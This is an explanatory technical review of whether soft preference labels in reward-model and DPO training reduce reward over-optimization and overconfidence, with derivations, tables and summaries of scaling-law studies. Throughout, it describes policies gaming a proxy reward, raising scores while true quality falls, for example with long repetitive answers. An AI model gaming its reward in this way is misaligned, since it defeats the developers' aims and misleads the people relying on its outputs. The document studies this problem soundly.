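# Soft Preference Labels as a Remedy for Reward Hacking and Overconfidence

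## Preference tuning, reward hacking and soft targets

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. A person or another AI model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then use many thousands of these choices to train the model to produce more of what the judges prefer. Leading chat assistants all go through some version of this.

Many pairs of responses are close in quality, and judges disagree about which is better. Yet the standard methods record each choice as a hard label, which treats one response as better with probability 1. This may contribute to overconfidence, where a model's stated probabilities are higher than its accuracy, and to reward hacking, where tuning raises a model's score while its responses get worse. A soft label replaces the 1 with a smaller number, such as 0.9. Researchers in image recognition have used soft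 labels to reduce overconfidence since 2015. It is much less clear whether soft labels also reduce reward hacking in language models.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure before they propose a shortcut. It starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. For each prompt x, developers draw two responses from this model and judges mark a winner. To turn winners into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the difference between two rewards fixes the chance of a win:

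P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the sigmoid, and the margin d is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The predicted probability that the winner is preferred is 50% at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and 95% at a margin of 3. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference between rewards.

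The reward model is a network, usually a copy of the language model with an extra output layer, that estimates r. Training minimizes −log σ(d) over the comparisons. The loss falls from 0.049 at a margin d of 3 to 0.0025 at a margin of 6, and never reaches zero. If a pair occurs only once in the data, widening its margin under a hard label therefore always lowers the loss, even if a panel of judges would have split 60 to 40. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at a finite margin.

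Next, developers tune the language model against these scores. Seen as a probability distribution over responses, the language model is called the policy, written π, and its starting version is π_ref. Tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref.

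This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that π_ref produces equally often, and suppose the reward model scores one of them 2 points higher. With β = 1, the tuned policy produces that response about 7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1 the ratio is e^20, or roughly 485 million to one. The exponent does not distinguish a real advantage from a scoring error, so a reward that is wrong by 2 points has the same effect as one that is right. Multiplying every reward by a constant, meanwhile, is the same as dividing β by it.

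Nobody can sum over all possible responses to compute Z(x), so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues found. They solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). In the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. The Bradley-Terry loss then contains nothing but the policy's own probabilities:

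−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward. Replacing −log σ with other convex functions yields related methods, which papers such as *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) group with DPO as direct alignment algorithms.

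### Reward over-optimization

A reward model is only an estimate, and optimizing hard against it exploits its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used both reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Throughout optimization, they could also track the gold score, which served as the true reward.

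The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. Reward over-optimization is the name for that last stretch, and it is the form of reward hacking that concerns us here. With s for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, simple curves fitted the gold reward R well:

best-of-n: R = s(a − b·s)
reinforcement learning: R = s(a − b·log s)

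The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at s = a/2b and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where its predictions held.

Larger proxy reward models did better. As they grew, b shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater distance. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference: a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, much as early stopping would, without increasing the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive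 to their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, half of any apparent gain is real, and more optimization still increases the true reward. Gao and colleagues' explanation weakens the case for soft labels as a remedy, because soft labels add information about the pairs in the dataset and none about responses outside it.

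Gao and colleagues used hard labels in this experiment, which record only the winner and not how confident the gold model was. They noted that this left the proxies' probabilities miscalibrated, and they corrected it afterwards by rescaling the proxy scores against a validation set of soft labels. The rescaling could not affect the best-of-n results, because multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which one is highest. They did not train any proxies on soft labels.

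DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the summaries against human ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak KL penalty, models often performed best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest degraded less, particularly under IPO, whose loss targets a fixed margin.

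Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that comparisons do not fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one comparison in which y₁ beats y₂ and one in which y₂ beats y₁. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy raises or lowers the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ by the same factor. A policy that gives each of them half the probability minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each almost none and puts the rest on y₃, a response no judge saw. Rafailov and colleagues do not extend the example to soft labels, but two opposite labels on one pair act exactly like a single label of 0.5, the softest possible, so even complete softening leaves y₃ unconstrained.

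These studies used models that are small and old by the standards of 2026, but later work has found the same pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on preference tuning, describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the decline, a DPO-trained model that answers simple queries at great length and with meaningless repetitions. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to DPO and reinforcement learning both maximizing an estimated reward as if it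 were exact. Their method keeps hard labels but trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which the policies agree. It improved on DPO in models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

The main revision concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derived a rule and found a good fit: the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

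√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Data run into steeply diminishing returns under this rule. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. It also implies that developers should let K grow no faster than log M, since any further movement exploits the proxy's errors. The tests selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not involve training a policy, so whether reinforcement learning obeys the same rule is still open.

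Aouad and colleagues also ran a version with noisy labels, drawing each winner at random with its Bradley-Terry probability. Gao and colleagues had always marked the higher-scoring response as the winner. The random draws reversed 33.6% of the labels, but the trend held with a slightly looser fit. That fraction depends on the scale of the gold model's scores, and we can infer little from it about human judges, but it gives an idea of how much uncertainty hard labels can leave out.

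### Overconfidence and calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match the frequencies of the events it predicts. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. An overconfident model gets fewer right than its confidence implies.

The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

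ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a reward model makes 200 predictions about which response a judge preferred. In 100 of them, it gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.95, and the judge agrees 80 times. In the other 100, the probability is 0.65, and the judge agrees 60 times. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins.

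A model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that assigned 0.5 to every pair would have an ECE of zero if it were right half the time. ECE also measures calibration only on the examples used to compute it, which becomes a serious limitation once a policy starts to produce different ones.

Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were far more overconfident than their smaller predecessors. They suggest, plausibly, that this happens because training can still lower the loss by making a network more confident after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the network's probabilities deteriorated. Training a reward model on hard labels creates the same pressure toward overconfidence, which would appear as overly large reward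 margins.

### Label smoothing and distillation

Label smoothing first appeared in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper by Szegedy and colleagues on image classification. They worried that hard labels encourage a network to push the score of the correct class ever further above the rest, which invites overfitting and makes the network slow to adapt. Their fix mixes each hard label with the uniform distribution over the K classes:

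target for class k = (1 − α) · [1 if k is correct, otherwise 0] + α/K

On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, label smoothing with α = 0.1 gave the correct class a target of 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. The error rate fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. A comparison between two responses has only two classes (K = 2), so the same α gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05. The smoothing mass ε is the probability given to the dispreferred response, which is 0.05 here, or half of α.

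Smoothing treats all examples alike. Knowledge distillation takes its soft targets from a second model, the teacher, and they differ from one example to the next. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that a teacher's small probabilities are informative: a picture of a BMW is unlikely to pass for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to pass for a carrot. To make such differences visible to the student, they divide the teacher's scores z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

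qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher's scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, which is almost the same as a hard label. At T = 5 they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's outputs at T = 20, it made 74.

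### From classifiers to policies

Limiting the confidence of the labels improves calibration in classifiers. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared networks trained with and without label smoothing. Label smoothing reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100, from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet, and from 0.056 to 0.019 in English-to-German translation. Reward models may benefit in the same way.

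But a classifier is tested on examples chosen by someone else, while a policy generates its own responses, and tuning favours those that score well. Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 responses sensibly but gives the other one, a bad response, the highest score. Only about 1 in 500 random test pairs would contain such a response, so accuracy and ECE would not reveal much of a problem. Yet best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 would return a bad response 63% of the time. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues found that for DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy's summaries.

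The classification results give another reason for caution. Müller and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which leaves the labels hard and divides all of a trained network's scores by one constant. It reduced the ECE to 0.021, 0.022 and 0.018 on the same three tasks, slightly better than smoothing each time. In preference tuning, a uniform rescaling like this does not change which response best-of-n sampling picks, and under the KL-regularized objective it has the same effect as a larger β, which developers can set directly. To remedy reward hacking in their own right, soft labels have to change which responses the reward model overrates, or by how much relative to the others, and they have to do so for responses that no judge has compared.

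## How softening a preference label changes the loss

Softening the label in the loss for a single comparison caps the reward margin that training aims for. This limits how much one wrong label can distort the rewards, but an example with three responses shows that the wrong response can still receive the highest reward.

### Infinite margins under hard labels

For a pair that occurs only once in the data, a wider margin d always lowers the hard-label loss. The loss's gradient with respect to d is σ(d) − 1, which is negative at every finite margin, so training pushes d towards infinity unless other data limit it.

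Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version of this for DPO. They assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Then, for any β, every policy that minimizes the DPO loss makes the winner infinitely more likely than the loser, relative to the starting policy. A larger β only slows the approach to this end point. The assumptions are more realistic than they look, since preference datasets usually hold one judgment per pair, or a few at most, and policies have billions of parameters.

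Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, a preference probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. A policy that is optimal for such rewards never produces the losing response, however large the KL penalty. Small samples can produce an estimated probability of 1 by chance. If 80% of judges prefer one response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and their labels will be identical to those for a pair on which all judges agree.

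Trained reward models do not have infinite margins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice because developers regularize them, and that this underfitting keeps the KL penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection. Training time also limits the margin. Under gradient descent with small steps, a free margin grows only about as fast as the logarithm of training time, so going from 0 to 6 takes roughly 18 times as long as going from 0 to 3. The infinite margin is best read as a constant pressure toward larger margins. How far a model moves under that pressure depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and any regularization.

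### A linear penalty on the margin

A soft label gives the preferred response a target of 1 − ε and the other response a target of ε. The loss becomes

L(d) = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

The definition of the sigmoid implies that log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d. Substituting this into the second term gives

L(d) = −log σ(d) + ε·d

The first term is the hard-label loss, unchanged. Softening adds a penalty equal to ε times the margin. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) derives this identity for a generative reward model, which reads both responses together and predicts the letter of the better one. The margin is then the difference between the model's scores for the two letters. The identity also holds for an ordinary reward model, and for DPO with the implicit reward in place of r.

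The gradient is now σ(d) − (1 − ε). It reaches zero when the predicted probability equals the target, at

d* = log((1 − ε)/ε)

This optimal margin is 6.91 for ε = 0.001, 4.60 for ε = 0.01, 2.94 for ε = 0.05 and 2.20 for ε = 0.1. It falls slowly as ε grows, and even a very small amount of smoothing makes it finite. The table compares the gradients at several margins. Training widens the margin when the gradient is negative and narrows it when the gradient is positive.

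| Margin d | Gradient, hard label | Gradient, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.400 |
| 1 | −0.269 | −0.169 |
| 2.20 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.018 | +0.082 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | +0.0997 |

*When Distance Distracts* (2025), a paper on bias in reward-model training, describes label smoothing as uniformly reducing the error term in the gradient across all pairs. This is accurate for margins below the optimum of 2.20, where smoothing subtracts 0.1 from the strength of every update. But the proportion removed grows with the margin, from a fifth at a margin of 0 to more than four fifths at a margin of 2. Above 2.20, smoothing reverses the update, which stops the margin from growing indefinitely. On a misordered pair, where d is negative, the linear term pushes toward a wider error, but the first term outweighs it.

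In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models for one pass over 99,926 comparisons. One version used smoothed labels, with the same ε for all comparisons from the same source and an average ε of about 0.04. If a model could set each margin freely, an ε of 0.04 would make the margin settle near 3.2, while hard labels would make it grow without limit. On 22,561 new pairs, the smoothed model's margins were on average 83% as large as the hard-label model's, and its accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points. The gap in margins was small because the hard-label model's margins had not grown very large after one pass, and it should widen with more passes.

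Lin and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed average ε, giving every pair the same ε produces the lowest average optimal margin when each pair's margin can vary freely. For example, softening every pair by 0.08 gives an optimal margin of 2.44. Softening half of the pairs by 0.01 and the other half by 0.15 keeps the same average ε but raises the average optimum to 3.16. Constant smoothing therefore shrinks margins the most on average, and it shrinks them as much for clear preferences as for near ties.

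Smoothing can also affect which response a model prefers. Wang and colleagues varied ε in an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark whose comparisons differ from the training data, peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1. Accuracy on new comparisons from the training distribution peaked at 71.9% with ε near 0.01. Values above 0.1 reduced accuracy on both tests. In a 3-billion-parameter version, smoothing with ε = 0.1 raised RewardBench accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6%.

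The ceiling on margins cannot by itself explain these accuracy gains. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, and if each margin could be set independently, smoothing would change its size but never its sign. In a network, however, all pairs share the same parameters. Smoothing plausibly helps because pairs with wide margins stop shifting weights that affect other pairs, and because a mislabelled pair does less harm to the predictions for similar pairs. The derivation does not show how large this benefit should be, or whether it extends to the unusual responses that a policy finds during optimization.

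### Two classes instead of many

Much of the evidence in favour of soft labels comes from classifiers with ten to a thousand classes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, write the penalty that label smoothing adds for K classes as

α × (score of the correct class − average score of all K classes)

With two classes, the average is halfway between the winner's score and the loser's, so the penalty is α·d/2. Since α = 2ε, this is the same ε·d as before.

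The soft-label formula carries over from image recognition to preference comparisons, but some of its effects do not. With 1,000 classes, label smoothing pushes the scores of the 999 wrong ones together, which works against any ranking among them, such as garbage truck above carrot for a picture of a BMW. Knowledge distillation instead teaches the student model that ranking. A preference comparison has only one wrong answer, so there is no such ranking for either method to affect.

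A soft label reduces each comparison to a single number, the strength of the preference, but that number can still be useful when it varies. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ with a target of 0.9 and beats y₃ with a target of 0.6. The optimal margins are 2.20 and 0.41, so y₃ must be better than y₂, although no judge compared them. Two hard labels would not show whether y₂ or y₃ is better, and neither would constant smoothing, because it gives both comparisons the same target.

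In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) explain that a student network learns comparatively little from a teacher's soft targets when there are only two classes. The information these targets carry about how the teacher generalizes grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the information in a hard label grows with the logarithm of that number. To measure the effect, they merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small images, into two groups of five. A small student network trained on hard two-way labels reached 89.1% accuracy. Training it to match a teacher's two-way probabilities added 1.0 percentage point.

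They then had the teacher divide each group into five subclasses of its own, and trained the student to match all ten probabilities. This improved on the hard labels by 2.3 points, although neither network was given the original categories. More than half of the benefit therefore depended on detail that two-way probabilities leave out. *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation* (2024) reports the same weakness in text classification, including on a sentiment dataset with two classes and 1.6 million examples. Its remedy also uses the teacher's internal representations, not just its output probabilities.

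Results from many-class distillation are therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn from soft preference labels. The argument for a ceiling on confidence still holds, because the linear penalty is the same for any number of classes.

### Three responses and one unlucky comparison

A ceiling might be enough if errors were harmful only when infinite. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that can be used to test this. They use a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which one repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown rewards. Each arm here represents a response to the same prompt.

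Three arms have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times and arms 1 and 3 once, choosing according to the Bradley-Terry model, so arm 1 has a 73% chance of winning each comparison. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the margin between arms 1 and 2, but the single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring arm 3. If it does, hard labels make arm 3's estimated reward infinitely higher than arm 1's, and the tuned policy always chooses arm 3. The other thousand comparisons cannot prevent this because none involves arm 3.

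Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of the example. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-arm problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards have an arbitrarily large expected loss on new comparisons. In their construction, each of the n comparisons in the dataset has a 1/n chance of being the rare pair. The pair then appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and that single comparison comes out wrong 27% of the time, so the failure occurs in about 10% of datasets. With more arms, the probability of at least one such failure approaches 1. Most pairs in real preference datasets have a single judgment, so they resemble the comparison with arm 3 far more than the thousand comparisons with arm 2.

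Zhu and colleagues do not apply constant smoothing to this example. The figures below are new calculations from the formulas above, for the case where arm 1 wins exactly 73.1% of its comparisons with arm 2.

When a response wins a share p of its comparisons, constant smoothing replaces p with

(1 − 2ε)·p + ε

With ε = 0.1, the target for arms 1 and 2 falls from 0.731 to 0.685, and the margin shrinks from 1.0 to log(0.685/0.315), or about 0.78. The single wrong comparison between arms 1 and 3 has a target of 0.9, so arm 3 leads arm 1 by 2.20. No comparison links arms 2 and 3, so the reward model can fit both margins exactly. The table shows the resulting policy for β = 1, with the reward of arm 1 set to zero and a starting policy that chooses each arm equally often.

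| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned reward, hard labels | 0 | −1.00 | +∞ |
| Learned reward, ε = 0.1 | 0 | −0.78 | +2.20 |
| Tuned policy, hard labels | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tuned policy, ε = 0.1 | 9.6% | 4.4% | 86.0% |

Preference tuning with smoothed labels lowers the policy's average true reward from 0.33 to about 0.10, while hard labels would lower it to zero.

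Choosing a different ε or β does not help. Write a for arm 3's lead over arm 1, and b for arm 1's lead over arm 2. The policy chooses arm 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(a/β) + e^(−b/β))

For any ε below 0.5, a is larger than b, because smoothing gives a unanimous record a higher target than a record of 73%. The two exponentials then add up to more than 2, which keeps the average true reward below one third. The average returns to one third only at ε = 0.5, where every margin is zero and the policy has learned nothing. Best-of-n sampling with a large n would choose arm 3 at any ε below 0.5.

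Smoothing does worse in the other 73% of cases, when the single comparison comes out right. The policy then chooses arm 1 with probability 0.64, compared with 0.73 under hard labels. Averaged over both outcomes, the true reward is about 0.49 with smoothing and 0.53 without it. This is partly because smaller margins keep the policy closer to its starting point, as a larger β would.

With ε = 0.1, more data on arms 1 and 2 would not correct their margin either, and it would stay near 0.78. With hard labels, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones as comparisons of every pair accumulate. Loss corrections for noisy labels instead move the targets away from one half.

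Constant smoothing limits the size of an error but doesn't correct its direction. It cannot do more because it treats a pair with one judgment the same as a pair with a thousand. The penalty ε·d applies once per comparison, so a thousand unanimous judgments multiply the whole loss by a thousand but leave its minimum at a margin of 2.20, the same as for a single judgment.

### L2 penalties and early stopping

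Two older ways of restraining a reward model can take the amount of evidence into account. The first is an L2 penalty, which adds the squared rewards to the loss:

total loss over all comparisons + (λ/2) × (sum of squared rewards)

The gradient of this penalty is λ times the reward, so it grows as rewards become extreme, while label smoothing adds a constant gradient of ε. More importantly, the penalty applies once per response, however many comparisons the response appears in, so it restrains a reward based on a single judgment much more than one based on a thousand.

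In the three-arm example, direct calculation shows that arm 3 loses its lead once λ exceeds about 1.5, while the margin between arms 1 and 2, which is well measured, only falls from 1.0 to 0.995. An L2 penalty can therefore correct the ranking with almost no effect on the comparison that has plenty of data.

The result depends on how the penalty is implemented. If training proceeds in batches and adds the penalty for every response each time it appears, the penalty grows with the number of comparisons, just as ε·d does, and arm 3 stays ahead at every λ. Other squared penalties do not limit the margin. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, BSR, which penalizes the square of the average reward in a batch. This keeps the rewards centred near zero, but a reward of +10 for the winner and −10 for the loser would incur no penalty.

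Early stopping is the second method. Zhu and colleagues show that if all arms begin with equal rewards, then after one gradient step over the whole dataset, each arm's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, when the single comparison goes the wrong way, arm 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, for a score of 461, far above arm 3 at 1 and arm 2 at −462. Label smoothing would multiply all three scores by 1 − 2ε at this first step, leaving their order unchanged.

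Zhu and colleagues offer this as one reason developers get good results from training reward models for only one or two passes. With hard labels, the advantage is temporary because, as training continues, the margin between arms 1 and 2 settles near 1 while arm 3's score keeps rising until it is the highest.

Stopping early also distorts scores. After one step, a response that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores 200, while one that wins 90 of 100 scores only 80, despite its much better record. Margins backed by plenty of data may still be far from their true values when training stops. In a neural network, where almost every pair is unique, the relevant count is presumably the number of similar comparisons in the data, which nobody observes directly. Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing, which softens labels most where comparisons are few. It is meant to keep the benefit of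 early stopping without these problems.

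## Calibration of the preference model and of the policy

Soft labels have worked best at improving calibration, but nearly all of the evidence comes from models that predict a label or the next word. Preference tuning also optimizes a policy against the model's predictions. At common settings of the KL penalty, this optimization pushes the policy to near certainty even when the predicted preferences are perfectly calibrated.

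### From image classifiers to instruction tuning

In 2019, Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing cut the ECE by at least half on all three tasks they tried, though temperature scaling did slightly better. In translation, the smoothed model produced better translations, but the hard-label model gave higher probability to the correct next words at every temperature they tried. Unlike ECE, that probability also depends on how well a model separates easy cases from hard ones. Smoothing can apparently improve calibration while making the probabilities less informative, and smoothed networks were also worse teachers in distillation.

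The same problem arises in language models during instruction tuning, the stage before preference tuning, when they learn to imitate good answers. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that this stage makes models overconfident. They tuned three open models on each of three instruction datasets, once with hard labels and once with smoothed labels that spread α = 0.1 of the probability over the whole vocabulary. They tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Smoothing lowered the ECE in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. (Two models have identical figures in one column of the results, which looks like a copying error.) The table gives the results on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, after tuning on the Tulu 3 dataset.

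| Model | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothed | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |

The benefit of smoothing shrank in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary size. A language model uses an internal vector of D numbers to compute a score for every token, and the size of those scores is at most proportional to √D. To be nearly certain of one token, the model has to score it far above all the others, and the required gap grows with the number of tokens. Its predictions therefore have a minimum entropy, or spread, which rises with vocabulary size and falls steeply as D grows. A small model with a large vocabulary cannot become very overconfident, so smoothing,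 which only lowers confidence, has little to correct.

Gemma 2 2B fits this explanation badly, because it was the most overconfident model in the table despite having a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a D of only 2,304. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap that Gemma places on its scores. But in their formula, smaller scores raise the minimum entropy, so a cap should make overconfidence harder. In any case, the entropy limit hardly matters for a preference model, which chooses between only two outcomes.

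In a follow-up study, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect extends to languages missing from the tuning data. They tuned similar models on data in widely used languages and tested them on the same questions translated into 29 languages in one benchmark and 42 in another. On the 42-language benchmark, Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of 0.051 before tuning. After tuning on one dataset, its ECE was 0.317 with hard labels and 0.044 with smoothing, while accuracy was about 37% either way. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, hard-label tuning raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and smoothing reduced this overconfidence.

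Smoothing lowered the average ECE in all 12 comparisons, although some reductions on the harder 29-language benchmark were tiny, such as from 0.159 to 0.153 for Llama 3.1 8B. This is encouraging for preference tuning, because a reward model also has to score responses unlike its training data. But the effect that carried over was mostly lower confidence. Accuracy changed by less than two points in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so smoothing did little to correct wrong answers, which is what a reward model needs when it overrates a bad response.

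### Three kinds of confidence

These experiments measured the probability that a model assigns to an answer, which is one of three quantities researchers call confidence, and none of them used soft preference labels.

| Quantity | Meaning | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | σ(d), the chance that a judge prefers one response to another | How often judges do prefer it |
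| Response probability | π(y given x), the chance that the policy produces a response | For short answers, how often they are correct; for open-ended text, there is no agreed standard |
| Stated confidence | Words in the response, such as "I am 90% sure" | How often such responses are correct |

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was better calibrated than their response probabilities. It is unclear whether stated confidence reflects anything inside the model or is just a plausible number to write.

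Soft preference labels directly affect only the preference probability. Even the calibration of this probability takes some care to measure, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. If every test pair lists the winner first, the first response wins 100% of the time, and a correct prediction of 0.7 looks underconfident. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by including each pair in both orders with opposite labels.

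Reward models do have room for better calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.267 for a 32-billion-parameter baseline on RewardBench and 0.052 for the best version of its own model, which predicts a probability for each possible quality rating. These errors were measured on ratings of bad, normal or good, not on pairwise preferences. Accuracy also rose from 70% to 91%, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of softer targets.

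The best soft label for calibration is the split among judges. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends collecting several annotations per example, despite the cost, because the resulting probabilities show where people disagree. If 70 of 100 judges prefer response A, the target should be 0.70. Constant smoothing with ε = 0.1 would lower it to 0.66, which makes a preference model underconfident about a pair whose split is already well estimated.

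### How a 70% preference becomes near certainty

Suppose that 70% of judges prefer response A to response B, and that the reward model has learned exactly this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective multiplies the starting odds of A against B by the exponential of this difference divided by β:

odds under π = odds under π_ref × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

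The last column of the table assumes that the starting policy produces A and B equally often and counts only these two responses.

| β | Factor on the starting odds | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.98% |

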